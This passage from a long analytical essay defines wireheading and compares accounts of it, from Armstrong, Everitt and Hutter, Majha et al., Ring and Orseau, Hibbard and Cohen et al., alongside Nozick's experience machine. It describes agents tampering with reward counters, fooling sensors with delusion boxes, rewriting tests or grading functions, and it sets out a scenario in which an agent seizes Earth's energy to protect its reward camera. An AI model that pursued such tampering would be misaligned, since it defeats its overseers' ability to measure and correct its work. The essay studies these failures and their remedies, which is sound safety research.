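A third definition comes from Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, who compare what an agent does with what it would have done if its own parts had been out of reach. They call an agent dualistic if its actions can affect only the state of the outside world. If its actions can also affect its observations, its reward, its beliefs or the functions that produce them, it is partially embedded. Let Π_D be the set of policies of the dualistic agent, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and Π_P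 the set for the partially embedded one. The partially embedded agent is wirehead-vulnerable if

Π_D ≠ Π_P

in every environment apart from certain trivial ones. If the two sets have no policy in common, it is strongly vulnerable, which means that it always wireheads.

For the tank, this means building two controllers that seek reward and differ only in the length of their arms. The long-armed controller wedges the float, while the short-armed one can't reach it and pumps instead. Their behaviour differs, so the long-armed controller is vulnerable. An advantage of this test is that we can run it by watching what the agents do, without looking inside them.

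Majha and colleagues tested the idea in simulated grids of between 7 and 20 squares a side, where an agent collected reward from dispensers and received a small penalty for moving. They added one blue square. In the simplest version, stepping on it permanently set the agent's reward to roughly 10¹⁶, the largest number the program could safely handle. In other versions, the square changed the reward function or what the agent observed. The agents had limited computing power and sometimes missed the opportunity, but those that planned far enough ahead consistently went to the blue square. Because the researchers placed the square in the grid, the experiment shows what a planner does with such an opportunity, but little about how it might come across one in a less controlled environment.

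The definition has two weaknesses. Taken literally, it requires the policies to differ in every non-trivial environment, so an agent wouldn't count as wireheading if tampering took more effort than it was worth in even one such environment. The definition is also too broad, as Majha and colleagues admit. An agent might use its access to its own parts to improve how it observes, as when a controller scrapes weed off its float. A controller that couldn't reach the float wouldn't do this, so the policies differ and a helpful repair counts as wireheading.

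### Ten thousand domes under three definitions

The small domes around the barometers divide the three definitions most clearly. Under Armstrong's they are wireheading, for the reasons already given.

By Everitt and Hutter's own examples, the AI in these cases has tampered with its input, although their general distinction seems at first to make the cases gaming, because the AI has not modified a barometer, a person or a wire. They count a picture glued in front of a camera as tampering with the input, even though the camera still works. They say the same of a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its hand where it looked to the person judging it as if it had. A dome around a barometer is very similar to a picture in front of a camera.

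To apply the third definition, we imagine a twin of the AI that also seeks high readings and can change the weather, but can't touch its barometers, its wire or its counter. The twin can still build domes, since domes are only walls and air. Because the twin would build them too, the domes are not evidence of wireheading. The AI has merely exploited a badly specified reward, which Majha and colleagues would call specification gaming. They conjecture that wireheading and specification gaming are the only two ways an agent's goals can differ from its designers' goals.

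They could avoid this result by counting the air next to a barometer as part of the observation, because they loosely define the observation as whatever directly affects the sensors. They call the choice of boundary difficult, and Everitt and Hutter also say there may be no clear line between the world and the agent's observation of it. The disagreement over the domes is about where to draw this line. Armstrong's verdict is closest to what most people would say, and it doesn't depend on how someone draws a diagram.

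| Act | Narrow channel | Gaming or tampering | Parts within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI overwrites its reward counter | Wireheading | Tampering | Wireheading |
| AI threatens the people who set its reward | Wireheading | Tampering | Not covered: no people in the model after launch |
| AI builds small domes around the barometers | Wireheading | Tampering, by the authors' examples | Specification gaming |
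| AI fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide | Not wireheading | Gaming | Specification gaming |
| Boat circles in the lagoon | Probably not wireheading | Gaming | Specification gaming |
| Controller scrapes weed off its float | Not wireheading | Neither | Wireheading |

### Which remedy fits

These differences matter most when someone has to repair the system. When an agent is gaming, the usual remedy is to change what earns the reward. DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour to a badly specified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. For the boat, OpenAI suggested having the program imitate human players, letting people evaluate its races, or training it on many similar games so that it would learn that races have a finish. Locking the score counter would not have helped, because the program never tampered with it.

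A more carefully designed reward does little to prevent tampering if the agent can replace it. Locks and encryption may help for a while, but Everitt and Hutter don't expect them to hold against more capable agents, and prefer to remove the agent's incentive to tamper. A designer can have the agent judge future states by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing the function later. To protect the feedback, the designer can base the reward on what the user would have said if the agent had followed a policy known to be safe. To protect the input, the designer can base the reward on the agent's own estimate of the state of the world, so that putting a picture in front of the camera doesn't change the reward.

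The remedies can also conflict. Everitt and Hutter recommend using continual user feedback to correct an agent that games its reward, but an agent that learns from feedback can tamper with that feedback too.

*Clarifying wireheading terminology* uses "wireheading" only for direct tampering with the reward signal, not for tampering with the reward function or its inputs. A commenter on the post would group all three because he thinks one remedy deals with them all, which is to have the agent evaluate plans by applying its current values to a model of the world. A cleaning robot built this way wouldn't break its camera, since it could predict that the rubbish would still be there. Another commenter replies that this depends on what the robot values. If its values came from a language model, it might give a very high rating to a plan described as typing a command and then feeling amazingly good.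 So the remedy works only if the agent has the right values to begin with.

Whether we call the domes input tampering or specification gaming, the designer has to reward the AI for the pressure of the whole atmosphere as the AI's own model represents it. Tamper-proof barometers would not help, because the barometers are already accurate.

### Usage in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly use "reward hacking" as the general term but agree on little about the categories within it. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists six kinds of reward hacking, including reward tampering (direct interference with reward mechanisms) and wireheading (an agent modifying its own reward processing). An AI that overwrites its reward counter would seem to belong under both.

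*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines wireheading as any manipulation of the measurement process, which is close to what Everitt and Hutter mean by tampering. It separates wireheading from other reward hacking because the two need different remedies. Ordinary reward hacking calls for a better-specified reward, while the remedy for wireheading is a design in which the agent cannot gain control of its reward signal.

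*AI Finds A Way* (2026) also divides reward hacking by remedy but puts the boundary in a different place. If the reward itself is flawed, the designer has to revise it. If the reward is reasonable but glitches in the environment let the agent bypass the challenge, the designer has to fix the bugs or add constraints. The paper acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy, because the reward and the environment define the task together.

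The most practical disagreement is over how to classify programs that edit the tests meant to check their work. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sorts reward hacking by the place the agent exploits, and groups rewriting tests with reward tampering. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, classifies modifying tests as "evaluation gaming" and uses "reward tampering" only for changes to the mechanism that computes the reward, such as overwriting a grading function so that it always reports a pass. Both acts would be tampering under Everitt and Hutter's distinction, because in both the program changes the process that scores it. Readers comparing how often two papers found reward tampering therefore need to check how each paper classified edited tests.

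## Which agents would falsify their own observations?

An agent that can tamper with its own sensors may still leave them alone, as the tank controller that scored the water did. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave four kinds of agent a delusion box and worked out which would use it.

### The delusion box

The four agents are variations on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI needs unlimited computing power, so nobody could build it. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected score. An ideal agent makes no reasoning mistakes, so if it falsifies its observations, the cause must be what it scores.

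Ring and Orseau divide everything outside the agent into an inner environment and the box. In the tank example, the inner environment contains the water, the pump and the float, and the box sits on the wire between the float and the controller.

1. The agent sends out an action with two parts: an ordinary action for the inner environment, such as "pump", and a short program *d* for the box.
2. The inner environment responds to the ordinary action and produces an observation *o*ᵉ. The water rises from 50 to 60 litres, and the float gives a reading of 60.
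3. The box runs the program on that reading, and the agent receives *o* = *d*(*o*ᵉ). If the program passes everything through unchanged, as it does at the start, the agent sees 60. If the program outputs 100 whatever comes in, the agent sees 100.
4. The agent adds what it saw to its history and chooses its next action.

The agent doesn't know at first that its actions have two parts, or that there is a box. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough to assign the box as high a probability as their argument needs. "Delusion" is therefore a slightly misleading word, since the agent has good reason to think that it sees 100 because it told the box to output 100. Ring and Orseau also assume that nothing can destroy the agent, though they drop this assumption later.

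### Four agents with the same box

The reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and its utility is that reward. It tells the box to replace the reward with a constant 1. Write *P* for the agent's estimate of the probability that a box exists, and *r̄* for the average reward it expects without using one. Using the box is worth at least *P* × 1 per step. Not using it is worth at most *P* × *r̄* + (1 − *P*) × 1, even if a world with no box would always pay the maximum. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

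*P* > 1 / (2 − *r̄*).

If *r̄* is 0.6, this threshold is about 0.71. This is the least favourable comparison for the box, because it assumes that an agent gets nothing if it tries to use a box that doesn't exist. An agent in a less extreme situation could start much earlier.

The goal-seeking agent scores 1 when its observations satisfy some goal, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. Suppose the goal is a reading of 100 and the tank holds 50 litres. Pumping takes five steps, so it is worth 2⁻⁵, or 1/32. A falsified reading takes one step and is worth 1/2 if the box exists, so the agent uses the box once *P* exceeds 1/16. Falsifying the reading works only because Ring and Orseau define the goal as a pattern in the agent's observations. It would not satisfy a goal about the water itself.

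The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 for each correct prediction of its next observation. Each mistake rules out roughly half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, so an environment that initially seemed unlikely takes more mistakes to identify. Suppose the agent starts by assigning a probability of 1/4 to environments with a box and 1/1000 to its actual environment. It then needs about two mistakes to conclude that it has a box, but about ten to learn how its world works. Once it thinks a box is more likely than not, it can avoid further mistakes by setting the box to output the same thing forever.

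The knowledge-seeking agent scores highest when its observations rule out as many environments as possible, so it looks for observations it can't predict. The box helps little with this, because the agent wrote the program and knows what it will output. With the same numbers as before, falsified observations can never bring the remaining probability below a quarter, because every environment with a box could have produced them. To bring that probability down towards one in a thousand, the agent has to look at the inner environment.

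Ring and Orseau claim only that this agent will not *consistently* use the box, which allows for an occasional experiment. Their argument is about a version of the agent that already knows the true environment, but they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

| Agent | What it scores | What it has the box output | Does it still observe the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward it receives | A reward of 1 | Yes, apart from the reward |
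| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy its goal | The shortest sequence that satisfies it | No |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions | Something easy to predict | No |
| Knowledge-seeking | Environments it has ruled out | Normally the true observations | Yes |

The reward-seeking agent's use of the box can be compared to human drug use, but Ring and Orseau point out that the agent, unlike the human, can still reason and take in information. They think the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are closer to the human case, because these agents blind themselves to the world.

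They conclude that a knowledge-seeking design may be best for a general artificial intelligence. That seems too generous, because such an agent behaves as intended only if someone intended it to seek knowledge. A knowledge-seeking controller wouldn't falsify the float's reading, but it might drain the tank to see what happened.

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, likewise remarks that the arguments for the first three agents "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". The arguments depend most on the assumption that exploration has already made the agent confident enough that the box exists. An agent that never tried the relevant actions might never use the box, however much it would gain from it.

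### When building a box pays

Ring and Orseau's agents find the box ready-made. A real agent would probably have to build one, which would take time and might not work. Suppose a reward-seeking agent has 100 steps left and ordinarily receives 0.6 a step. Building a box takes 10 steps, during which it receives nothing. A working box then pays 1 a step for the remaining 90 steps, while a failed one leaves the reward at 0.6. If *p* is the chance of success, the two plans are worth

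- carrying on as usual: 100 × 0.6 = 60
- building the box: 90 × [*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0.6] = 54 + 36*p*.

Building is the better choice when 54 + 36*p* > 60, or *p* > 1/6. The agent should therefore try to build even if it expects to fail four times out of five.

More generally, with *N* steps left, *k* steps of building and an ordinary reward of *r*, building pays when

*p* > *kr* / [(*N* − *k*)(1 − *r*)].

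The more steps an agent has left, the smaller the chance of success it needs for building to be worthwhile. With 1,000 steps left, a chance of one in 66 is enough. With 25 or fewer, building can't increase its total reward even if success is certain, because too little time remains to make up for the reward lost during building. An agent also has less to gain from building when its ordinary reward is high. At 0.9 a step, an agent with 100 steps left would get the same total reward whether or not it built a box that was certain to work.

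None of this applies to a controller that scores the water itself. If the water's actual value is 0.6, building a box is worth 54 and carrying on is worth 60, whatever the chance of success.

### Treating the reward as evidence

A designer may not know how to write a utility function for what people want. Reward is attractive because people can give it without writing one. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) tried to keep this advantage while removing the incentive to wirehead.

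Their version of the delusion box alters only the reward. Someone, here the farmer, looks at the true state *s* and issues an inner reward *ř* = *u*\*(*s*), where *u*\* is the true utility function. The agent never sees *ř*. It sees the observed reward

*r* = *d*(*ř*),

where the delusion function *d* describes what happens to the signal on the way. The identity function, *d*(*ř*) = *ř*, leaves the reward unchanged. A constant function outputs the same number whatever comes in. A float wedged at the top acts as the constant function *d*(*ř*) = 1, so the agent observes 1 even if the farmer's inner reward is 0.5.

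In value reinforcement learning, the agent treats the observed reward as evidence about *u*\* and tries to maximise *u*\* itself. This isn't enough to prevent wireheading, as Everitt and Hutter show with a chess program that is unsure whether it is supposed to win. It considers two possible utility functions:

| | Probability | Value of a neutral position | Value of a lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
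| *u*₁ | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| *u*₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The program can reach either position, and it can also set its reward sensor to any number. If it loses on purpose and sets the sensor to 1, it will observe a reward of 1 in a lost position. Only *u*₂ gives a lost position that value, so the program will become certain that *u*₂ is correct and that it has done as well as possible. The program will have faked the evidence for the goal that is easier to satisfy. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further restriction, an agent of this kind values every action exactly as a reward-seeking agent would.

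Their restriction compares two predictions. *B*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that the agent will observe reward *r* in state *s*, given what it expects of its sensors. *C*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that the true utility function assigns *r* to that state, which the agent gets by adding up the probabilities *C*(*u*) of all the candidates for which *u*(*s*) = *r*. The agent may take an action only if

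*B*(*r* | *s*) = *C*(*r* | *s*)

for every reward and every state that might follow. In the lost position with the sensor fixed at 1, *B*(1 | *s*) is 1 but *C*(1 | *s*) is only 1/3, so the program may not do this.

The restriction works because it stops the agent from choosing an action in order to change its mind in a particular direction. Averaged over the rewards it might observe, its later belief in each utility function equals its present belief:

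Σᵣ *B*(*r* | *s*) *C*(*u* | *s*, *r*) = Σᵣ *C*(*r* | *s*) × *C*(*u*) *C*(*r* | *s*, *u*) / *C*(*r* | *s*) = *C*(*u*).

The value of an action *a* then reduces to

*V*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) *C*(*u*) *u*(*s*),

summed over states and utility functions. The observed reward has dropped out. Losing honestly is worth (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3, and the neutral position is worth 0, so the program has no reason to lose. It can still learn from the reward it actually gets. Everitt and Hutter compare this with a fridge: deciding to look inside tells you nothing about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk does.

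An attraction of this design is that nobody has to list the actions that count as wireheading. It does need several assumptions, however:

- The two predictions must agree whenever the sensors are working properly.
- At least one permitted action must always be available.
- The agent must not falsify its reward by accident.
- The agent takes only one action and receives one reward. Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences for later work.

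To make the predictions agree, designers can work backwards from a few states in which they are sure the agent's reward is genuine. Everitt and Hutter did this in a simulation with ten candidate utility functions, and two such states were enough. The simulation had 20 states, made by combining five conditions of the world with four delusion functions. The reward-seeking agent always chose a state that fixed its reward at the maximum. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only undeluded states. Both agents could move directly to any state, so the simulation tests the algebra more than how well the method would work in a complicated world.

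The restriction doesn't detect delusion as such. For example, a sensor stuck at 0 satisfies it in a neutral position, where both utility functions predict 0 anyway. The restriction also can't stop somebody else from wireheading the agent.

### Scoring a model of the world

Hibbard's approach replaces the reward signal with a model-based utility function. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then computes utility from the state of that model. Hibbard illustrates this with his dogs. He can't see them, but he thinks they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. He cares about their happiness, so he has a reason to avoid delusions that would stop him from knowing how they are.

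The agent can seldom be sure what state the world is in, so it averages over the possibilities. If *q* is the learned model, *h* the history of actions and observations, and *z* a possible history of the model's hidden states, then

*u*(*h*) = Σ *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) *u*_q(*h*, *z*).

In the second of Hibbard's two small examples, a variable in the world is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps, and then the world picks a new value at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next value, and it can replace what it observes with anything it likes. If it watches the real variable, it guesses correctly on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it always falsifies its observations, it loses track of the variable and its average falls to 0.5. The agent therefore leaves its observations alone.

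An agent that scored 1 for matching the *observed* value would falsify its observations, because it could make them agree with every guess and score 1 each time.

The reason this works is that an agent scoring the world has to estimate the state of the world accurately, and it needs true observations to do so. Hibbard notes an exception. If the world is completely predictable and the agent has already learned how it works, further observations add nothing, so the agent no longer has this reason to protect them. He also admits that two examples don't amount to a proof about agents in general. (He does offer a proof, under separate assumptions, that an agent won't rewrite its own utility function.)

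One objection is that the agent builds its model from observations too. Anja Heinisch faced this objection when she replaced AIXI's reward with a utility function over histories. Her *Universal agents and utility functions* describes specifying a utility function as strictly harder than specifying a reward, but also strictly safer. A reader replied that it is still difficult to explain the difference between real and apparent utility to a machine that has only sensory data.

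This argument does not show that every agent will falsify its observations, because an agent can judge the plan before carrying it out, as the tank controller did with the float.

The objection is much stronger against the claim that the agent will score the right thing in the first place. The designer has to describe what to score before the agent has learned its model, for example as "the level of the liquid in the tank", and hope that the description matches the correct part of the model. Hibbard accepts that a description may match nothing, or more than one thing. If the float has never jammed, the reading and the water level have always moved together, so the description could match the reading instead.

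The agent would then wedge the float, no matter how accurate its model is. Everitt and Hutter formalize this failure as a utility function that assigns each state the reward the agent would observe there, including any effect of the delusion. They rule this out by requiring the utility function to depend only on the part of the world outside the delusion.

### Can an agent tell the reward from what it stands for?

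Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that an agent cannot learn from observations alone what its reward is for. People send a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, and the agent must work out what that something is. It may conclude that they were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself. No observation can refute this, because a reward arrived every time they indicated satisfaction.

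Their main example is a magic box that displays a number for how well things are going in the world. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent could conclude that its reward follows either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. As long as nothing blocks the camera's view of the box, both explanations make the same predictions.

The agent can test whether its reward follows the number on the box or the number the camera sees by holding a card with a 1 on it up to the camera. The reward goes to 1, so it doesn't simply follow the number on the box. No experiment could show that the reward doesn't follow the number the camera sees, since every reward reaches the agent through the camera.

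The card only shows that the camera is easy to fool, and people still care about the number on the box. But this explanation also predicts a reward of 1 when the card is in place, so the agent could observe forever without finding evidence for it over the alternative. To act on this explanation, the agent needs a reason to favour it that didn't come from its rewards.

The proposals by Hibbard and by Everitt and Hutter both provide such a reason. In Hibbard's, the designer supplies a description of what matters. In Everitt and Hutter's, the designer supplies a set of candidate utility functions and some states with trustworthy rewards. The 2022 argument, which Hutter also co-authored, is therefore compatible with both proposals. It shows that an agent needs this extra information and can't make up for lacking it by being more intelligent.

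To get from this ambiguity to an agent that actually interferes, the argument needs further assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking up explanations of how its environment works.
- It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on the result.
- It has no strong built-in bias against the explanation that involves the camera.
- It can test the two explanations cheaply.

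The earlier numbers illustrate the last of these. Suppose the agent gives up one step's reward of 0.6 to run the test, and has 99 steps left afterwards. If the camera explanation is right, the agent gains 0.4 on each of those steps, or 39.6 in all. The test is worthwhile if the agent gives that explanation a probability of more than 0.6/39.6, or one in 66, so it can be worthwhile even if the agent thinks the explanation is unlikely.

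The assumption about bias is more doubtful. For a program that has only ever seen chess positions, "reward comes from winning" might be a far simpler explanation than one involving a computer somewhere that stores the results. Such a large difference in simplicity is less plausible for an agent that has to deal with the physical world, because its model already includes cameras and computers.

The argument that interference would endanger people relies on two more assumptions. The first is that an agent with enough different actions available can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out. The second is that a sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker opponent at any game it is possible to win. In an article for The Decoder, the researchers describe an agent that keeps trying to raise the probability that the camera will see a 1 forever. Because it could always use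 more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans, it would compete with people for all the energy on Earth.

Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem, along with their concerns about each. One is myopia, which means making the agent care only about the near future. This could help, since in the delusion box calculation the box was never worth using with 25 steps or fewer. But a myopic agent is less useful for long tasks. Another option is imitation learning, where the agent copies what people do instead of seeking reward. LawZero, an AI safety organisation, says in its profile *Michael Cohen* that Cohen has since worked mostly on agents that violate the assumptions, "with some success".

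Critics have questioned whether the argument applies to the systems people build. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) lists it among writings on the dangers of advanced AI, and criticizes most of them for relying on abstract concepts from classical AI without grounding those concepts in modern machine learning. A neural network shaped by training may not work like an ideal planner that compares explicit hypotheses about its reward.

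Other critics deny that an agent trained with reward must be trying to get reward. A monk may refuse a narcotic that he expects to feel better than any meditation, for the same reason that Hibbard refuses methamphetamine. Cohen answers that an agent can't do well across many unfamiliar tasks without deliberately pursuing reward. If we keep giving it new video games, for example, it has to find out what produces points in each one and then do that.

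This is a good reason to expect such an agent to form theories about where its reward comes from, but a weaker reason to expect it to want the reward for its own sake. An agent could pursue points to win games and have no interest in a machine that displayed a high score.

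## Simulated worlds and cut links to the senses and to action

Unlike an agent that uses a delusion box, the person in the best-known thought experiment about false experience doesn't know, while inside, why her experiences are so good. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate a person's brain so that she thinks and feels she is writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her head. She picks two years of experiences from a large library, which businesses have compiled by researching other people's lives. She then comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two years. Others can plug in too, so she doesn't need to stay outside to look after them.

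### Why Nozick would not plug in

Nozick assumes that we would refuse to plug into the experience machine, and he gives three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and Nozick thinks there is no answer to whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave, kind or witty. He adds that plugging in is a kind of suicide. Finally, the machine confines us to a world made by people, with no contact with any deeper reality.

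Nozick then imagines further machines to address the first one's shortcomings. A transformation machine would first turn the customer into whatever sort of person she wanted to be. A result machine would produce any result in the world that she would have produced herself. He still objects that these machines would live our lives for us.

In 1989 Nozick returned to the subject with stricter conditions. The customer now enters the machine for the rest of her life and forgets that she entered, friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and an optional random device keeps her life uncertain. Nozick compares this to the life of a man whose friends only pretend to admire his work, whose partner is secretly unfaithful and whose children detest him, although he never finds out. Few people would wish such a life on their own children, however happy it felt. The deceived man is happy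 because he believes his family loves him, and he wants that belief to be true.

This explanation closely fits the two-utility definition of wireheading. The man's true utility depends on whether his family loves him, and his substitute utility depends on whether he believes they do. Someone who wants to be a great novelist and enters the tank comes to believe he is one without having written a novel. Since he chose the tank, he has also wireheaded himself.

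Nozick also thinks that connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it, so the machine would be a poor choice even for a convinced hedonist. We don't need this claim to judge whether she is wireheaded. If he is right, she is mistaken about what is worth wanting, but she still gets what she wants, so on the considered-values reading she is not wireheaded.

In the original version, the customer leaves the tank every two years for a few minutes or hours, and during that time he knows where he has been. His reaction is some evidence of whether the tank met his goal. If he is dismayed to find that he has written no novel and made no friends, it did not. If he doesn't mind and picks another programme, perhaps it did, although two years of bliss may also have changed what he wants. The 1989 version provides no such evidence because nobody leaves the tank.

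### Direct and indirect wireheading

Writers disagree about whether a false world counts as wireheading. In *The Wirehead Problem*, Tyler describes wireheads as agents that have short-circuited their reward systems to get pleasure without doing anything useful. One of his examples is a program meant to find prime numbers that instead raises its counter of primes without testing any numbers. Tyler later proposed "utility counterfeiting" as the general term and divided it into the "wirehead problem", in which an agent gets utility directly, and the "pornography problem", in which it manipulates what reaches its senses. Under this division, the experience machine is an example of the pornography problem.

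The division keeps the word "wireheading" close to its original meaning, a rat with an electrode in its brain. It also helps engineers, because locking the prime counter would not keep false images out of a camera. But the same agent may be equally happy with either method, and it seems odd to use different words depending on which was easier. Tyler himself doesn't separate the two in *The Wirehead Problem*, where he describes a superintelligence that is given the task of cooling the planet and plunges its thermometers into liquid nitrogen. His later division would exclude this case from the wirehead problem, because the superintelligence manipulates its senses.

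Tyler dislikes the word "delusion" for this second group because a delusion is a conviction held against the evidence, and a man looking at pornography knows that he is looking at pictures. But the group also includes the person in Nozick's tank, who is deluded and doesn't know that what they see is false.

Yampolskiy calls sensory illusions "indirect wireheading". He imagines a machine that receives a task, builds a virtual world in which the task is complete, and enters it. The term groups this machine with one that overwrites its reward, because both have the same failing, while marking the different route it took. It also makes the category very broad. Yampolskiy counts television, books, films, photographs and video games as human delusion boxes, on the ground that they satisfy the reward function but not an outside observer who wants results in the real world. A machine has such an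 observer because somebody built it to do a job, but a woman reading a novel probably wanted a story, and she has no outside observer unless we count evolution again.

The 2012 two-utility definition covers both routes without distinguishing them. This is the better rule for deciding whether something is wireheading, because the answer doesn't depend on how the agent is wired. It doesn't help with the remedy, but Yampolskiy's distinction between "direct" and "indirect" can.

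Under the definition, only agents can be wireheaded, and agency depends partly on how well an agent's model matches reality. A customer in the tank with a completely false picture of the world is hardly an agent, so the definition hardly applies to him. Judging him at the moment he chose the tank, when he still knew what it was, avoids this problem.

### Changing one link at a time

Nozick's tank cuts the links from the world to the customer's senses and from his actions to the world. Electrodes replace the signals from his eyes and ears, and nothing he tries to do has any effect outside the tank. Other cases cut only one link or neither, and some cut both without doing the same harm.

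| Case | Do the senses report the outside world? | Do actions reach the outside world? |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse wears a headset that makes every patient look well | No | Yes |
| A novelist enters Nozick's tank | No | No |
| A paralysed man watches his house through a camera | Yes | No |
| A rat stimulates its own brain | Yes | Yes |
| A woman has lived in a simulation since birth | No | No |
| Two friends live in a shared simulation | No | No |
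| A player immersed in a game wants her simulated city to thrive | No | No |

Suppose the nurse put on the headset because sick faces upset her. She can still hand out medicine that works, but she no longer notices who has a fever. If she cares about her patients' health, she has wireheaded herself. Still being able to act may even make things worse, because she keeps treating real people based on false information.

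Falsifying one's own senses isn't always wireheading. To reach an injured climber, a rescuer who is afraid of heights might wear goggles that show a meadow in place of a sheer drop but still clearly mark the edges of the path. She has falsified her own observations, and she feels better than the facts warrant. But she isn't wireheading, because the goggles also help her achieve her goal of reaching the climber.

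Whether a novelist in Nozick's experience machine really writes a novel depends on how the machine works. If the programme supplies every sentence, he has only the experience of writing, and Nozick suspects that a person on the machine would make no real choices. A more flexible machine might let him choose the words himself. He would then have written a novel, although nobody outside could read it. He may have achieved his goal if he only wanted to write a great book, but not if he wanted people to read it.

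A mathematician could lose even less, because a proof is just as valid in a tank as at a desk. If the machine leaves her reasoning alone, she can still prove theorems. If it only gives her the feeling of having proved something, she is like someone who dreams of a marvellous idea and wakes to find that it is gibberish. The machine cuts the same two links in both cases, but she gets a false signal of success only in the second. Cutting an agent's links to the outside world is therefore not sufficient for wireheading.

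The paralysed man sees through his camera that the roof is leaking and can do nothing about it. He fails to achieve his goal, but nothing makes him believe he has achieved it, so he isn't wireheaded. If he only wanted to know what was happening to the house, he hasn't failed.

Nozick's result machine closely resembles this case. Its owner sees real results that he did nothing to bring about. The machine can satisfy a man's desire for his village to have enough food, but not his desire to feed the village himself. If he comes to feel proud of having fed it, his pride is based on a false belief.

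The rat's links to its senses and to action are intact, and the current still raises its reward, so an agent can wirehead without cutting any link to the world.

Whether an agent loses anything in the tank usually depends on what its goal refers to. Tomasik's *How likely is wireheading* describes two kinds of agent. A simple learner that optimises raw input gives up nothing it was trying to get, while an agent with goals in the outside world would lose nearly everything. When a person with goals in the outside world does plug in, he has probably misunderstood the machine, is wrong about what he values, like Stan, or can't resist something he would rather not want.

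### People who have never been outside

The woman who has lived in a simulation since birth lacks the same two links as the novelist in the tank. But in her case nobody replaced a true picture of the world with a false one, and it is doubtful that hers is false.

The philosopher David Chalmers, who holds that virtual worlds are real, pointed out in 2005 that everyday beliefs inside a simulation may be true. When this woman thinks there is milk in the fridge, she may be thinking about simulated milk in a simulated fridge, in which case she is right if the simulation contains some. Nozick raised the question of whether the machine's experiences make up a real world in 1989, but set it aside as metaphysics. The answer affects whether a simulated life counts as wireheading. If the woman's wishes are about the only milk, work and friends she has ever known, she can fulfil them inside the simulation,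 and there is no gap between apparent and real success to exploit.

Chalmers's point is less helpful for a newcomer to a simulation. A father who plugs in and watches a simulated graduation has not seen his daughter graduate, even if the simulated ceremony is real in its own way, because his wish was about a particular girl outside the simulation. If his words and wishes gradually came to refer to things in the simulation, his goal would have changed, and the earlier rule was to use the values he held when he chose.

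A lifelong inhabitant of a simulation can still wirehead by the standards of her own world, for example by taking simulated heroin or wedging the float in a simulated water tank. The simulation can also deceive her by those standards. Suppose she becomes a physicist and studies the laws of her world, but the machine sends her telescope pictures that the simulation's own physics could never have produced. Her theory will then be wrong about the simulation as well as about everything outside it. She hasn't wireheaded herself, because she didn't cause the deception, but her excitement at each apparent discovery is no longer a sign that she has discovered anything.

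Some of her goals may also concern the world outside the simulation. If she becomes a philosopher and spends her career trying to prove that she doesn't live in a simulation, she fails, regardless of what we conclude about the milk example.

The same distinctions apply to software. Yampolskiy warns against confusing a delusion box, which an agent uses on itself, with "AI-boxing", in which people confine a potentially dangerous AI. If a tank controller's makers test it in a simulation, it is not wireheading when it fills the simulated tank, because that is what they want it to do. If they later connect it to the farmer's tank and it finds a way to feed itself the old simulation, it has substituted simulated water for the real water they now want, even though its inputs and outputs could be exactly the same as in the test.

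### Company, and goals inside the simulation

The person in Nozick's tank is alone, and many people who reject the tank may have this in mind. In 1989 Nozick considered a version in which everyone is in the same tank and receives a matching part of the same illusion. He objected to it less than to the solitary version, but still objected, because we want our shared world to be the actual one.

His description leaves open whether the two people actually communicate. If they receive matching halves of a conversation that neither chose to have, they only seem to be talking. If one decides what to say and the other hears it and answers, their friendship is as real as one conducted by telephone. In that case, if all they wanted was each other's company, they have it, and neither is wireheaded.

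It also matters whether the other people in a simulated world are conscious. A sufficiently detailed simulated person might be, but a machine could save computation by filling the world with crude figures that disappear when the user looks away, and by making him find them convincing. A man who married one of these figures would feel happily married, but if he wanted a wife, he would have only a substitute.

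A shared simulation still can't satisfy every goal. Someone who wants to rid the world of malaria makes no progress there, and someone who wants to know how stars form may learn only how the simulation's designers modeled them. But many ordinary ambitions, such as winning a contest one might have lost, depend more on other people than on physical matter.

De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points to Second Life, an online virtual world whose users find meaning and fulfilment in what they do there. This is good evidence that people can have worthwhile goals inside a simulation, but weaker evidence that they don't mind being deceived, since users know they are in a virtual world and can log out.

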